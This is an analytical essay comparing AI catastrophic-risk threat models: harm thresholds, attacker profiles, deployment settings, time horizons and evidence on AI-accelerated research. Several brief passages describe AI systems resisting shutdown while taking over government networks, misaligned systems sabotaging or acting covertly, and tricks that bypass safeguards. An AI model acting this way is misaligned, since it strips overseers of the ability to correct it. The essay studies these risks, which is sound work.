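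The best-known figures in the research literature come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, in their introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). They loosely define a global catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being on a global scale. A disaster with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses would qualify, while one with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage would not, and they don't specify where the threshold lies between the two.

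### The thresholds side by side

| Definition | People | Money | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident | Death, serious injury and damage |
| OpenAI, compliance framework | More than 50 killed in one incident | More than $1 billion in one incident | Cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; loss of control |
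| OpenAI, own policy | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Biological and chemical weapons; cyber attacks; AI that improves itself |
| Anthropic, own policy | No general figure; COVID-19 as the benchmark for new weapons | No figure | Existential threats; destabilisation of global systems |
| UK National Risk Register | Score of 1 to 5 | Score of 1 to 5 | Seven dimensions of harm to the country |
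| US federal law (2022) | No figure | No figure | Serious harm or setback to civilisation worldwide |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Too few at 10,000 deaths, enough at 10 million | Too little at $10 billion, enough at $10 trillion | Serious damage to human well-being worldwide |

Three invented events show how much the differences matter. In the first, a criminal group uses an AI model to make a toxic gas and releases it in a railway station, killing 60 people and causing $300 million in damage. In the second, an AI-assisted cyber attack shuts down hospitals and water treatment across a region, causing 5,000 deaths and $8 billion in losses. In the third, an engineered virus kills 20 million people around the world and costs $12 trillion. We assume a model materially contributed to each event and consider only whether the harm is large enough to count as catastrophic.

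| Definition | 60 deaths | 5,000 deaths | 20 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, compliance framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, own policy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, own policy | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |
| UK National Risk Register | Scored, if in the UK | Scored, if in the UK | Scored for its effects on the UK |
| US federal law (2022) | No | Probably not | Yes |
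| Bostrom and Ćirković | No | No | Yes |

Everyone would recognise the virus as a catastrophe. The railway attack counts as one under California's law and OpenAI's compliance document, but a researcher who studies global catastrophe could ignore it. The cyber attack is the hardest of the three to classify. It would be among the deadliest attacks in modern history, and OpenAI's own policy clearly covers harm on that scale, but people could disagree about whether it fits Anthropic's "plain meaning". An event with 500,000 deaths would be even harder to classify at the global level, because it falls in the range that Bostrom and Ćirković left undefined.

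Unlike the other definitions, the register grades harm and limits it by place. If the railway station were in Paris, the attack would barely affect the scores British officials assign, though it could still meet California's figure. The five-point scale also has a ceiling, so an event a hundred times worse than one that scores 5 would also score 5. Emergency planners can tolerate this because they would need every available resource in either case, but it makes the register a poor source for telling a national disaster from a global one.

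### Harms that deaths and money miss

Suppose AI systems gradually take over running a government's computer networks and resist every attempt to shut them down. Nobody dies in the first year, and the economy grows. This would not yet count as a catastrophe under the thresholds in California's law, even though people may have permanently lost the ability to correct what the systems do.

OpenAI's policy comes close to covering this case. The company tracks a danger closely only if it meets five criteria, which OpenAI developed partly by drawing on Meta's framework. Two of them are that the harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines in deaths, injuries and dollars, and that it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. A permanent loss of control in which no one was hurt would be impossible to remedy but, taken by itself, would not count as severe. OpenAI does track AI that improves itself,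 partly because very fast progress could make it harder to keep AI under human control, but it has no way to measure the harm of losing that control.

Anthropic's policy deals with the problem by looking at later consequences. Its threshold for misaligned systems concerns sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe, so the harm is a change in probability. This can be turned into expected deaths:

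expected deaths = increase in probability × deaths if the catastrophe happens

If sabotage raised the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected loss would be 0.001 × 8 billion, or 8 million lives, which is comparable to the death toll of COVID-19. If it raised the chance by one in 10 million, the expected loss would be 800 lives. This method puts irreversible harm on the same scale as other harm, but the result depends almost entirely on a probability that nobody can currently measure.

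The harm from concentration of power is also hard to count, because a small group that used AI to take permanent control of a country might kill very few people. Anthropic's threshold for automated research mentions rapid disruption of the global balance of power. At that level, the company recommends that developers show that even insiders with the most access, up to the chief executive, could not get significant help from the models in causing catastrophic harm. The policy does not state how large or lasting a shift in power would have to be.

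OpenAI's documents have included or left out political manipulation depending on how each one defined harm, though the danger has stayed much the same. The company removed persuasion from the *Preparedness Framework* in 2025 because it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He pointed out that the earlier version had a Critical threshold for content persuasive enough to move almost anyone to act on a belief, and argued that OpenAI must still do its part even if society also needs to respond. The company's 2026 compliance framework does cover harmful manipulation, including election interference and campaigns to undermine democratic processes. OpenAI has not set capability tiers for it and considers monitoring after release a better safeguard than testing beforehand.

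Researchers who write global scenarios usually count permanent disempowerment, where people no longer decide anything important, as a catastrophe even if everyone survives. US federal law is narrower, because the 2022 act reserves "existential risk" for outcomes that would result in human extinction. The act would cover permanent disempowerment only as a setback to civilisation, which it surely would be. Two experts in the same meeting could therefore use the word "existential" and mean different outcomes.

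A definition based on single events can also miss harm spread across many smaller ones. If criminals carried out 100 separate AI-assisted attacks in a year and each killed 40 people, 4,000 people would die without any incident reaching California's threshold. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes how safety engineers separate societal risk, the probability of an event with many deaths, from individual risk, the yearly probability that a given person dies. A measure of individual risk would clearly reflect the 100 attacks, but California's law and OpenAI's compliance framework count only large single events as catastrophic.

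### Should the thresholds match?

There is a good case for different thresholds, because people use them to make different decisions. SB 53 obliges large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. Publishing is a small burden compared with the death of 50 people, so a low threshold makes sense. The consequences are much heavier under OpenAI's policy, which requires the company to halt further development of a model that reaches a Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. If a company stopped work on every technology that might contribute to 50 deaths, it would probably not build much. Researchers choosing between projects have reason to set the threshold higher still, since many people already work on crime and few work on the survival of humanity.

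The trouble starts when someone uses a conclusion reached with one threshold to answer a question about another. Suppose a lab announces that its new model poses very little risk of severe harm, by which it means at least 2,000 deaths. A regulator may take this as reassurance about an attack that kills 60. The statement provides none. The two probabilities are related in only one direction:

P(at least 2,000 deaths) ≤ P(at least 50 deaths)

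If both estimates cover the same period and the same kinds of attack, the risk of the smaller event is at least as high as the risk of the larger one. It can be high even when the risk of the larger event is low.

A lab could solve this by publishing its estimate for several sizes of harm. In an invented example, it might put the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills at least 50 people at 4%, at least 2,000 at 0.5%, and at least 10 million at 0.001%. A state regulator, the lab's own safety team and a catastrophe researcher could each find the figure they need from the same estimate. These figures would be part of a crosswalk, which converts the categories and units of one threat model into those of another.

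Money needs a separate column because the existing definitions imply very different dollar amounts per life. California's law puts $1 billion alongside 50 people, or $20 million per person. OpenAI's policy, at the lowest reading, puts $200 billion alongside 2,000 people, or $100 million per person. Bostrom and Ćirković's definition implies $1 million per person. These figures were never meant as prices for a life, but a single rate for converting deaths into dollars would match at most one of the three definitions. Irreversible loss of control also needs its own entry, probably in words.

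Publishing wide ranges would help answer the objection that nobody has the data for such estimates and that a figure like 0.001% would look far more certain than it is. The objection is a weaker reason to publish nothing, because even a statement that a threat model is meant to cover only attacks that kill thousands of people would prevent the regulator's mistake. OpenAI's compliance framework already says that the company's other policy may define catastrophic risk differently, and Anthropic's policy has a similar footnote. Both companies have to apply two definitions to the same models, so their staff are well placed to explain what a finding under one definition means under the other.

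Different thresholds therefore seem justified, but only if readers can convert between them, and at present they mostly have to guess. Stelling and colleagues also favor explicit figures because they let outsiders see when a company weakens its standards. If OpenAI replaced "thousands" with "large numbers" while rewriting its policy, outsiders couldn't tell whether the threshold had changed.

Khlaaf and Myers West would take the choice of threshold away from AI companies. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis for nuclear power, who thought that a technologist's role in a democracy is only to measure risk, and that society should decide how much of it to accept. A lab could publish risk estimates for several sizes of harm without accepting that whole argument, and legislators could apply whatever threshold they preferred. They can't do that if the lab reports only whether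 a model has crossed the lab's own threshold.

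## Which attackers, targets and settings are assumed

Two threat models can both classify 5,000 deaths as a catastrophe but cover very different attackers. One might cover a chemistry student with a laptop, and the other a foreign intelligence service with a thousand staff. Safeguards that stop the student may barely slow the intelligence service. A finding that an AI model "gives attackers little help" is therefore hard to use unless the reader knows which attackers the testers considered, what those attackers were after, and in what setting.

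### How AI companies describe attackers

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) collects every description of an attacker in the safety frameworks of twelve AI developers as of 21 April 2026. Eight frameworks describe someone who might use a model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and six describe someone who might use it for hacking. The frameworks from Cohere, Naver, Nvidia and xAI describe no attacker for either.

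| Developer | Attacker in weapons misuse | Attacker in cyber misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Moderately skilled, such as a person with undergraduate-level knowledge of hacking |
| Anthropic | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds; expert-backed teams for new weapons | None |
| G42 | A person with introductory biology experience | "A determined actor" |
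| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Well-resourced state actors" |
| Magic | An expert or a non-expert with malicious intent | A talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing |
| Meta | From small cells with little skill to well-resourced, highly skilled groups | No profile, only a comparison with the work of expert teams |
| Microsoft | People with a science or engineering education, or a PhD | From "low-skilled" to "well-resourced and expert" |
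| OpenAI | Novices with a basic technical background; experts; terrorists | Lone actors; professional hackers |

Magic, which develops AI for programming, gives the fullest profile of an attacker. A tester could apply it by recruiting a computer science student, setting a three-month limit and a budget, and seeing how far the student got. The label "low-skilled" is much less useful, since one test team might recruit teenagers who download hacking tools and another might recruit junior programmers. Magic's profile is still odd, though, because few people at undergraduate level have $1 million to spend on computing. Nearly all of the forty terrorist plots in western Europe that Zhang used to estimate attackers' budgets cost less than $50,000.

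The choice of attacker can largely determine the result of a test. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models did biosecurity tasks about four times as accurately as novices with only internet search. The same gain may not hold for a trained microbiologist, who already knows much of the material and may mostly want help with planning.

Anthropic has changed the attacker it assumes since Zhang's cut-off date. In April its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons covered "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". Since a revision in May, it has covered a "well-resourced team", for example a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from top universities. To meet the threshold, a model would have to replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom such a team would otherwise need to recruit.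 An earlier threshold, added in March 2025, covered help for moderately resourced state programmes. A government that based a scenario on the 2025 wording would now be planning for a different attacker from Anthropic's. OpenAI's descriptions may change too, because it is rewriting its main safety policy.

Zhang surveyed only published policies. A company whose policy names no attacker may still describe one in detail in an internal document or in the report that accompanies a model. The survey is therefore good evidence of what outsiders can check, but it probably understates what the companies have worked out.

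### Two ways to classify an attacker

Zhang proposes that companies describe every attacker by the same six attributes, each divided into four or five tiers. One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory and has been planning for several months.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | The graduate researcher |
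|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Types prompts into existing products | Develops techniques nobody thought possible | 2 of 5: runs their own copy of a model |
| Knowledge of the subject | None | Intuitive mastery | 3 of 5: can plan an approach |
| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | An institution with 100 or more members | 1 of 5: works alone |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities | 2 of 4: has access through a university |
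| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | 1 of 5: under $1,000 |
| Time | Under a day | Over six months | 4 of 5: one to six months |

Zhang based the tiers for money and time on real cases. For example, the September 11 attacks cost roughly $900,000 in today's money, and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme. The evidence on time is weaker. For physical attacks, Zhang used records of how long terrorists spent planning, but the figures for cyber attacks measure how long intruders stayed in a network before anyone noticed them, which is a different phase of an attack. Zhang treats both measures as rough proxies.

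*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, has the narrower aim of working out who could steal a trained model. After interviewing 32 experts, RAND's researchers ranked attackers in five classes, each able to do everything the classes below it can. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and applies them to the theft of research ideas.

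| RAND's class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | 1 | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers working alone |
| 3 | 10 | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled employees |
| 4 | 100 | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

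The graduate researcher would be in class 1. Several months of preparation would fit class 3, but the researcher has little money, no team and no obvious skill at breaking into computers. A degree in microbiology doesn't help with stealing a model, but it is the main reason to worry about biological misuse. A lab that reused its security team's "class 1" rating in a biological threat model would badly underestimate this person.

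If the researcher then takes a job at an AI company and gains access to its secrets, they move from RAND's class 1 to class 3. RAND groups insiders with criminal syndicates because both take a similar investment to defend against. All six of Zhang's tiers could stay the same, since tier 2 for infrastructure already covers privileged access through an employer.

Similar labels add to the confusion. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, so it did not claim the protection against RAND's class 3 that the label might suggest. Anthropic reasoned that its weapons threat model depended on many people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that bypassed the safeguards than from theft by an employee.

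Zhang's tiers allow 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 12,500 profiles, compared with RAND's five. The detail helps with test design. For the graduate researcher, for example, Zhang suggests recruiting participants with real expertise and testing how well a model helps with planning. But the profiles have no natural order. The tiers alone don't show whether a patient biologist with no money is more dangerous than an impatient gang with $500,000. RAND accepts the loss of detail because a company deciding how much security to buy needs some kind of ranking.

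### Sustainability ratings as a warning

Assessors who choose their attributes separately can reach different results, as investors have seen. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), whose results Zhang cites, compared six agencies that rate companies on their environmental, social and governance record. The correlations between agencies' ratings ran from 0.38 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that two agencies' ratings moved perfectly in step and 0 that they had no linear relationship. Differences in scope, meaning which attributes the agencies assessed, contributed 38% of the divergence. The three economists had to build a common set of categories before they could compare the ratings.

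Tests of AI models are also hard to compare when each lab picks its own attacker because, as Zhang points out, each lab then measures improvement from a different baseline. For example, one lab might find that its model raises undergraduates' success at a laboratory task from 5% to 20%, while another finds that its model raises postdoctoral researchers' success from 50% to 55%. The first model seems to help more, but the second might have helped the undergraduates just as much.

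A shared list of attributes would remove only part of the disagreement. The remaining 62% of the divergence in the ratings came mainly from agencies measuring the same attribute in different ways. Assessments of attackers could easily diverge for the same reason. In Zhang's example, the graduate researcher has little experience of AI beyond ordinary consumer products, which sounds like tier 1 for skill, but Zhang assigns tier 2.

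The analogy has limits. Researchers can correlate rating agencies' scores because the agencies assess the same companies, but AI labs mostly test their own models against their own assumptions about attackers, so there are no matching scores to show how far the labs disagree.

### Criminals, states and machines

National planners tend to sort attackers by who they are, typically hostile states, terrorists and criminals. This suits governments because intelligence services, counter-terrorism units and the police divide their work in much the same way. But these categories do not convert easily into levels of capability. RAND's class 3 includes criminals, terrorists and industrial spies, and a terrorist could belong to any of the three lowest classes. If a lab announces that its model helps "low-skilled actors", an official cannot tell which part of the government the threat concerns most.

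The comparison between companies and governments is weaker than the one among companies. Governments have good reasons not to publish detailed profiles of their enemies, so officials may know much more about likely attackers than public risk registers show. RAND's experts also agreed less about what the two most capable classes of attacker could do than about the other three, so the evidence is weakest for the state attackers that national security officials probably fear most.

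Global scenarios often have no human attacker. *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations* (Ireri, Abungu et al., 2026) summarises a classification with four sources of catastrophic risk: malicious use, AI races, failures inside organisations, and rogue AI. Only malicious use requires a person who wants to cause harm. In a race, rival states or companies may cut corners for fear of falling behind, and could cause a disaster that none of them intended. An attacker profile is of little use in such a case. The analyst needs to know what each party believes about the others and what would get them all to slow down.

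A misaligned AI system also fits Zhang's attributes badly. A system inside a lab might have expert knowledge and access to enormous computing resources, but no money of its own and no organisation in the usual sense. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic assesses different qualities, including whether its models could act covertly and how likely they are to be misaligned without anyone knowing. It also considers misalignment that someone causes deliberately. That threat involves both a human attacker and a dangerous system, so an analyst who sorted every threat into "misuse" or "loss of control" might count it twice or leave it out.

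### The lab as defender, target and contributor

In most threat models about misuse, the lab is a defender. *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* (McPhillips, 2026) reports that Anthropic blocked multiple accounts whose activity could have supported biological weapons development. The attackers in this kind of threat model are customers, whom the lab can monitor and cut off.

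When the threat is theft, the lab is the target, and the attackers are usually much stronger. For known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic recommends precautions against opportunistic theft of a model. For new weapons, it recommends security roughly at RAND's level 4, which should stop most ordinary operations by leading intelligence agencies. It adds that labs would not need to treat one another as threats to their models if they all belonged to a credible industry-wide safety regime. Whether a rival lab counts as an attacker therefore depends on a political development that no single company controls, and a company could reasonably take its assumption about rival labs from a global scenario.

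The danger also depends on what the attacker wants to steal. A frontier model is a very large file that a lab can keep on guarded servers, but a research idea can leak through a conversation or a screen that someone else can see. Amateurs (class 1 attackers) who couldn't copy a model might therefore still learn how to build a better one. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even these attackers could feasibly obtain such ideas in several ways, including through exposed passwords and careless former employees.

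In global scenarios, the lab often contributes to the danger. Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on developers' choices, such as which safeguards they install, how carefully they train a model, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. One company's caution may not be enough, because a lab that slows down alone can leave less careful rivals to set the pace.

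A company can hold all three roles at once. If a foreign intelligence service steals a model that a company trained in a hurry and guarded poorly, the company was both the model's defender and the target of the theft, and its haste contributed to whatever the thieves do next. Models are left exposed when planners at each level expect somebody else to defend them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that companies may need government help to reach the highest levels of protection. If a government assumes that companies can guard their own models, and a company assumes that foreign spies are the government's problem, neither prepares to stop this theft.

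### Developers that publish no attacker description

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are largely missing from the published record. Zhang names DeepSeek and Minimax among those that have mostly not publicly described the attackers they assume. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes six companies that had signed a set of international safety commitments but had not published a framework when METR compiled the list. Minimax, Mistral AI and Zhipu AI are among the six. Some of these companies may have published one since.

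The gap matters because open-weight developers have the fewest options after a release. The US telecommunications agency NTIA points out that people can run an open model on their own computers, which makes misuse harder for anyone to monitor. The developer cannot block an account or withdraw the model. RAND adds that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. Open-weight developers can therefore do little as defenders and have no weights left to protect from theft, but they may still have contributed to harm from misuse.

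Open weights also change which attackers are plausible. Someone who can only type prompts into a company's chatbot has to get past its safeguards. With an open model, one expert can remove the safeguards and share the altered version with thousands of people who could not have removed them themselves. Zhang's attributes describe one attacker at a time, so an analyst would have to remember that a novice may be using a model that an expert has altered.

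Some companies develop both kinds of model, and a developer can study the problem before release. Zhang recounts how OpenAI examined what attackers might do with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released in August 2025. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge and troubleshooting, and the company concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities to those already available. A national planner who relied only on published frameworks would learn a fair amount about people who misuse commercial chatbots but much less about people who download and alter a model.

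### Settings outside the West

The damage an AI system can do depends on where people use it. Ireri and colleagues argue that developers design and validate most safety evaluations in Western environments, and that these evaluations can miss routes to severe harm in African countries. They are most concerned about frontier AI in under-resourced, closely interdependent infrastructure. They describe risk as the combination of a hazard and the vulnerability and exposure of the people or systems it could affect. A laboratory test of a model mostly measures the hazard.

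Suppose a city uses an AI system to send out ambulances, and the system fails for an hour. If the city has a second control room and experienced staff, they take over and most patients are fine. If there is only one control room, one mobile network and nobody who remembers the old procedure, the same failure could leave a whole region without emergency care. A criminal would also need less skill and money to cause a disaster in the second case. An attack that requires an attacker in RAND's class 3 in one country might require only class 1 in another.

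Ireri and colleagues set their threshold for severe harm at the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or an economic loss equal to 5% of a country's GDP. That loss would be $500 million for a $10 billion economy and $1 billion, the same as California's threshold, for a $20 billion economy. OpenAI's financial threshold starts at hundreds of billions of dollars, more than most African countries produce in a year, so a disaster could wreck one of their economies without reaching it.

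They also require a severe risk to be sudden: the harm must develop fast enough to overwhelm a society's ordinary ability to cope. How fast that is also depends on the setting, since a government with money and spare hospital capacity has longer to respond. They therefore suggest adapting threat modelling to places with poor internet access, limited technical expertise, weak state capacity or armed conflict. A national threat model copied from a richer country would probably get some of these conditions wrong, even if it described the AI model accurately.

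The setting seems to matter less for the causes of misalignment. Ireri and colleagues conclude that Africa is unlikely to produce distinct kinds of misaligned behaviour, and that unfamiliar conditions there are more likely to expose failures that could occur anywhere. If they are right, a lab in California could learn about its model from a failure in Nairobi, even though the lab's own tests might not reliably predict the damage there.

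Their case rests mainly on argument, and comparing results from the same evaluation in two settings would strengthen it. A continent is also a very broad unit for this purpose. Egypt and the Central African Republic differ greatly in power supply, internet access and exposure to conflict, so their planners would need different assumptions about the likely attackers and the damage those attackers could do.

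## Time horizons and the assumed pace of AI progress

How much help an attacker can get from AI also depends on the year. A threat model that fits what a microbiology graduate could do with AI in December 2026 may badly underestimate what the same graduate could do with better AI in 2028. Companies, governments and catastrophe researchers use different time horizons, and they disagree about how much AI will improve over them.

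### How far ahead each level looks

Anthropic's risk reports are mostly about the present. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and each covers its models as of a single date no more than 30 days before publication. That date was 15 July for the August 2026 report. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the misalignment section assesses only existing models, although it includes the ways they could corrupt later ones. He would have liked projections as well, and thinks that a one-month lag, which would have seemed fine a year earlier, now seems long.

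The UK's National Risk Register has a longer time horizon, with assessment periods of two or five years. The Government Office for Science set its five AI scenarios in 2030. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) chose the same end date for *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026), which has four scenarios in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates.

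Threat models with a wider scope do not always have longer time horizons. The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, writes about the whole world but is most worried about a date before 2030. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a rapid climb to superhuman AI during 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, although their median estimates were somewhat later. The DeepMind researchers gave no date for their path to human extinction.

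| Document | How far ahead it looks | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk reports | Mainly the models that exist on the coverage date | Every three to six months |
| UK National Risk Register | Two years for malicious acts, five for other risks | Editions in 2023, 2025 and 2026 |
| UK government AI scenarios | 2030 | New set in 2026; an earlier set had the same end date |
| OECD scenarios | 2030 | Published in 2026 |
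| AI Futures Project forecasts | Until AI surpasses human experts, which could be 2027 | Roughly every quarter |

### How quickly the assumptions change

The version history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a rough measure of revision speed. The company issued four versions in the 29 months after September 2023, then five between 24 February and 8 July 2026, an average of 34 days apart.

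The number of versions overstates how much changed. The February version was a complete rewrite, but the 29 April version dealt with oversight, such as the power of the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside reviews. The May version changed the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The versions of 2 April and 8 July changed the threshold for automated research, which Anthropic admits "has proven difficult to operationalize". An official who copied that threshold into a national plan in March would have had to update the wording in April and again in July to keep it current.

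National and international scenarios can't keep up with this pace. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, worked on its AI scenarios from August 2024 to April 2025 and kept revising them to reflect new developments. That is about eight months for one set of scenarios, compared with less than five months for Anthropic's five versions. CFG also states an official cut-off date for the content, which takes little effort and lets a reader in late 2026 see that the scenarios leave out a year and a half of progress.

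### Converting a probability from one period to another

Two probabilities can look alike and cover different periods, so an analyst has to convert them before comparing them. If an event has the same chance p of happening each year, the chance that it happens at least once in T years is:

1 − (1 − p)^T

Here 1 − p is the chance of getting through one year without the event, and raising it to the power T gives the chance of getting through all of them. To find the yearly chance from a probability P over T years, the formula runs the other way:

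p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T)

A 5% chance over two years is therefore 1 − 0.95^(1/2), or about 2.5% a year. Over five years it becomes 1 − 0.95^(5/2), or about 12%.

| Stated probability | Six months | One year | Two years | Five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% over two years | 1.3% | 2.5% | 5% | 12% |
| 5% over five years | 0.5% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5% |

Time horizons matter even within a single national risk register. The UK register assesses attacks over two years and industrial accidents over five. If officials gave an attack and an industrial accident a 5% chance each, both would get the same score, but the attack would be about two and a half times as likely in any given year. The register's 5–25% band for attacks is equivalent to 12–51% over five years.

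A lab's figure can look smaller still because it covers less time. Suppose a lab considers only the six months until its next risk report and puts the chance of a serious AI-assisted attack at 1.3%, or calls it "very low". If the risk stays constant, that is equivalent to a government estimate of about 5% over two years.

Multiplying a probability by the ratio of the time horizons works reasonably well when the probability is small. Five years is 2.5 times as long as two, so a 5% chance over two years becomes 12.5% over five, which is close to the correct figure. The method fails badly for large probabilities. It would turn a 40% chance over two years into a certainty over five, when the correct figure is 72%.

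### When the yearly chance is not constant

The formula assumes that every year is equally dangerous. That may be reasonable for earthquakes, but it is a poor assumption for AI-assisted attacks if the models keep getting better. When the chance changes from year to year, the calculation needs a separate figure for each:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T)

Each p is the chance that the event happens in that year if it has not happened already. The figures below are invented, and each row gives a 5% chance over the first two years. The yearly chance halves in the first row because defences improve, stays the same in the second because nothing changes, and doubles in the third because AI improves quickly.

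| Yearly chance | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves | 3.4% | 1.7% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 6% |
| Stays the same | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 12% |
| Doubles | 1.7% | 3.4% | 6.7% | 13.5% | 27.0% | 44% |

A 5% risk over two years is compatible with all three rows, so it is of very little use for estimating the risk in the fifth year. An analyst who uses the simple formula to extend the UK register's two-year figure for an attack to five years ignores the reason for the shorter period. It would be better to ask the assessors for a separate estimate of the later years, along with the AI progress they are assuming. Real progress is also less smooth than in any of the rows, since the danger could jump on the day a company releases a new model.

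### A doubled rate of progress

Anthropic's threshold for automated research defines fast progress fairly exactly. Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The doubling is measured against the fastest pace the company sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed much to research.

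Doubling the pace of AI progress means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold gain. A year at double the pace would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Doubling the pace of AI progress would require researchers to speed up by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in an ordinary year, for a combined ninefold gain, so two years of progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress (3 × 3 × 3) in one.

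Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra, who works at the AI evaluator METR but had no part in its investigation of Anthropic, uses a simple model in which labour and experiments matter equally:

research output = √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Tripling research output with the same computing power requires nine times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, but thinks the current figure may be nearer ten because researchers make the easiest discoveries first and later ones take more work. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times. These numbers are rough and would change a lot with a different balance between labour and experiments, but they show how much AI could transform a company's research before replacing anyone.

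In a May review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy paid too little attention to the possibility of substantial acceleration before research is fully automated. METR also found that Anthropic had drawn too much from a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, partly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

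By the autumn, METR's evaluators thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold, though they agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two in its public report. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) recounts that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. The disagreement was narrow, because most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then.

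METR published a broader study on the same day. AP (2026) summarized the finding as Anthropic developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The estimate is uncertain, and outsiders cannot check most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative.

Five days later Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. A day before the filing, it had said in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the research is heading.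 An official who read only the model's documentation would probably treat automated research as a distant problem. The filing is not much help with planning either, since it gives no date for the expected acceleration and no estimate of its size.

### Disagreement about the pace

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind saw no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview that The News International covered on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

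The two statements may not conflict. If ordinary research is getting harder, AI could supply a large share of the gains and only keep the overall rate of progress steady. Anthropic considered this case when it revised its policy in July and decided it would not cross the threshold, because there would be no strong reason to expect acceleration. A company could therefore depend heavily on AI for its research and truthfully report no speed-up. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer results or a different measure in mind.

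The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts repeatedly. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. In November, after METR's study, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

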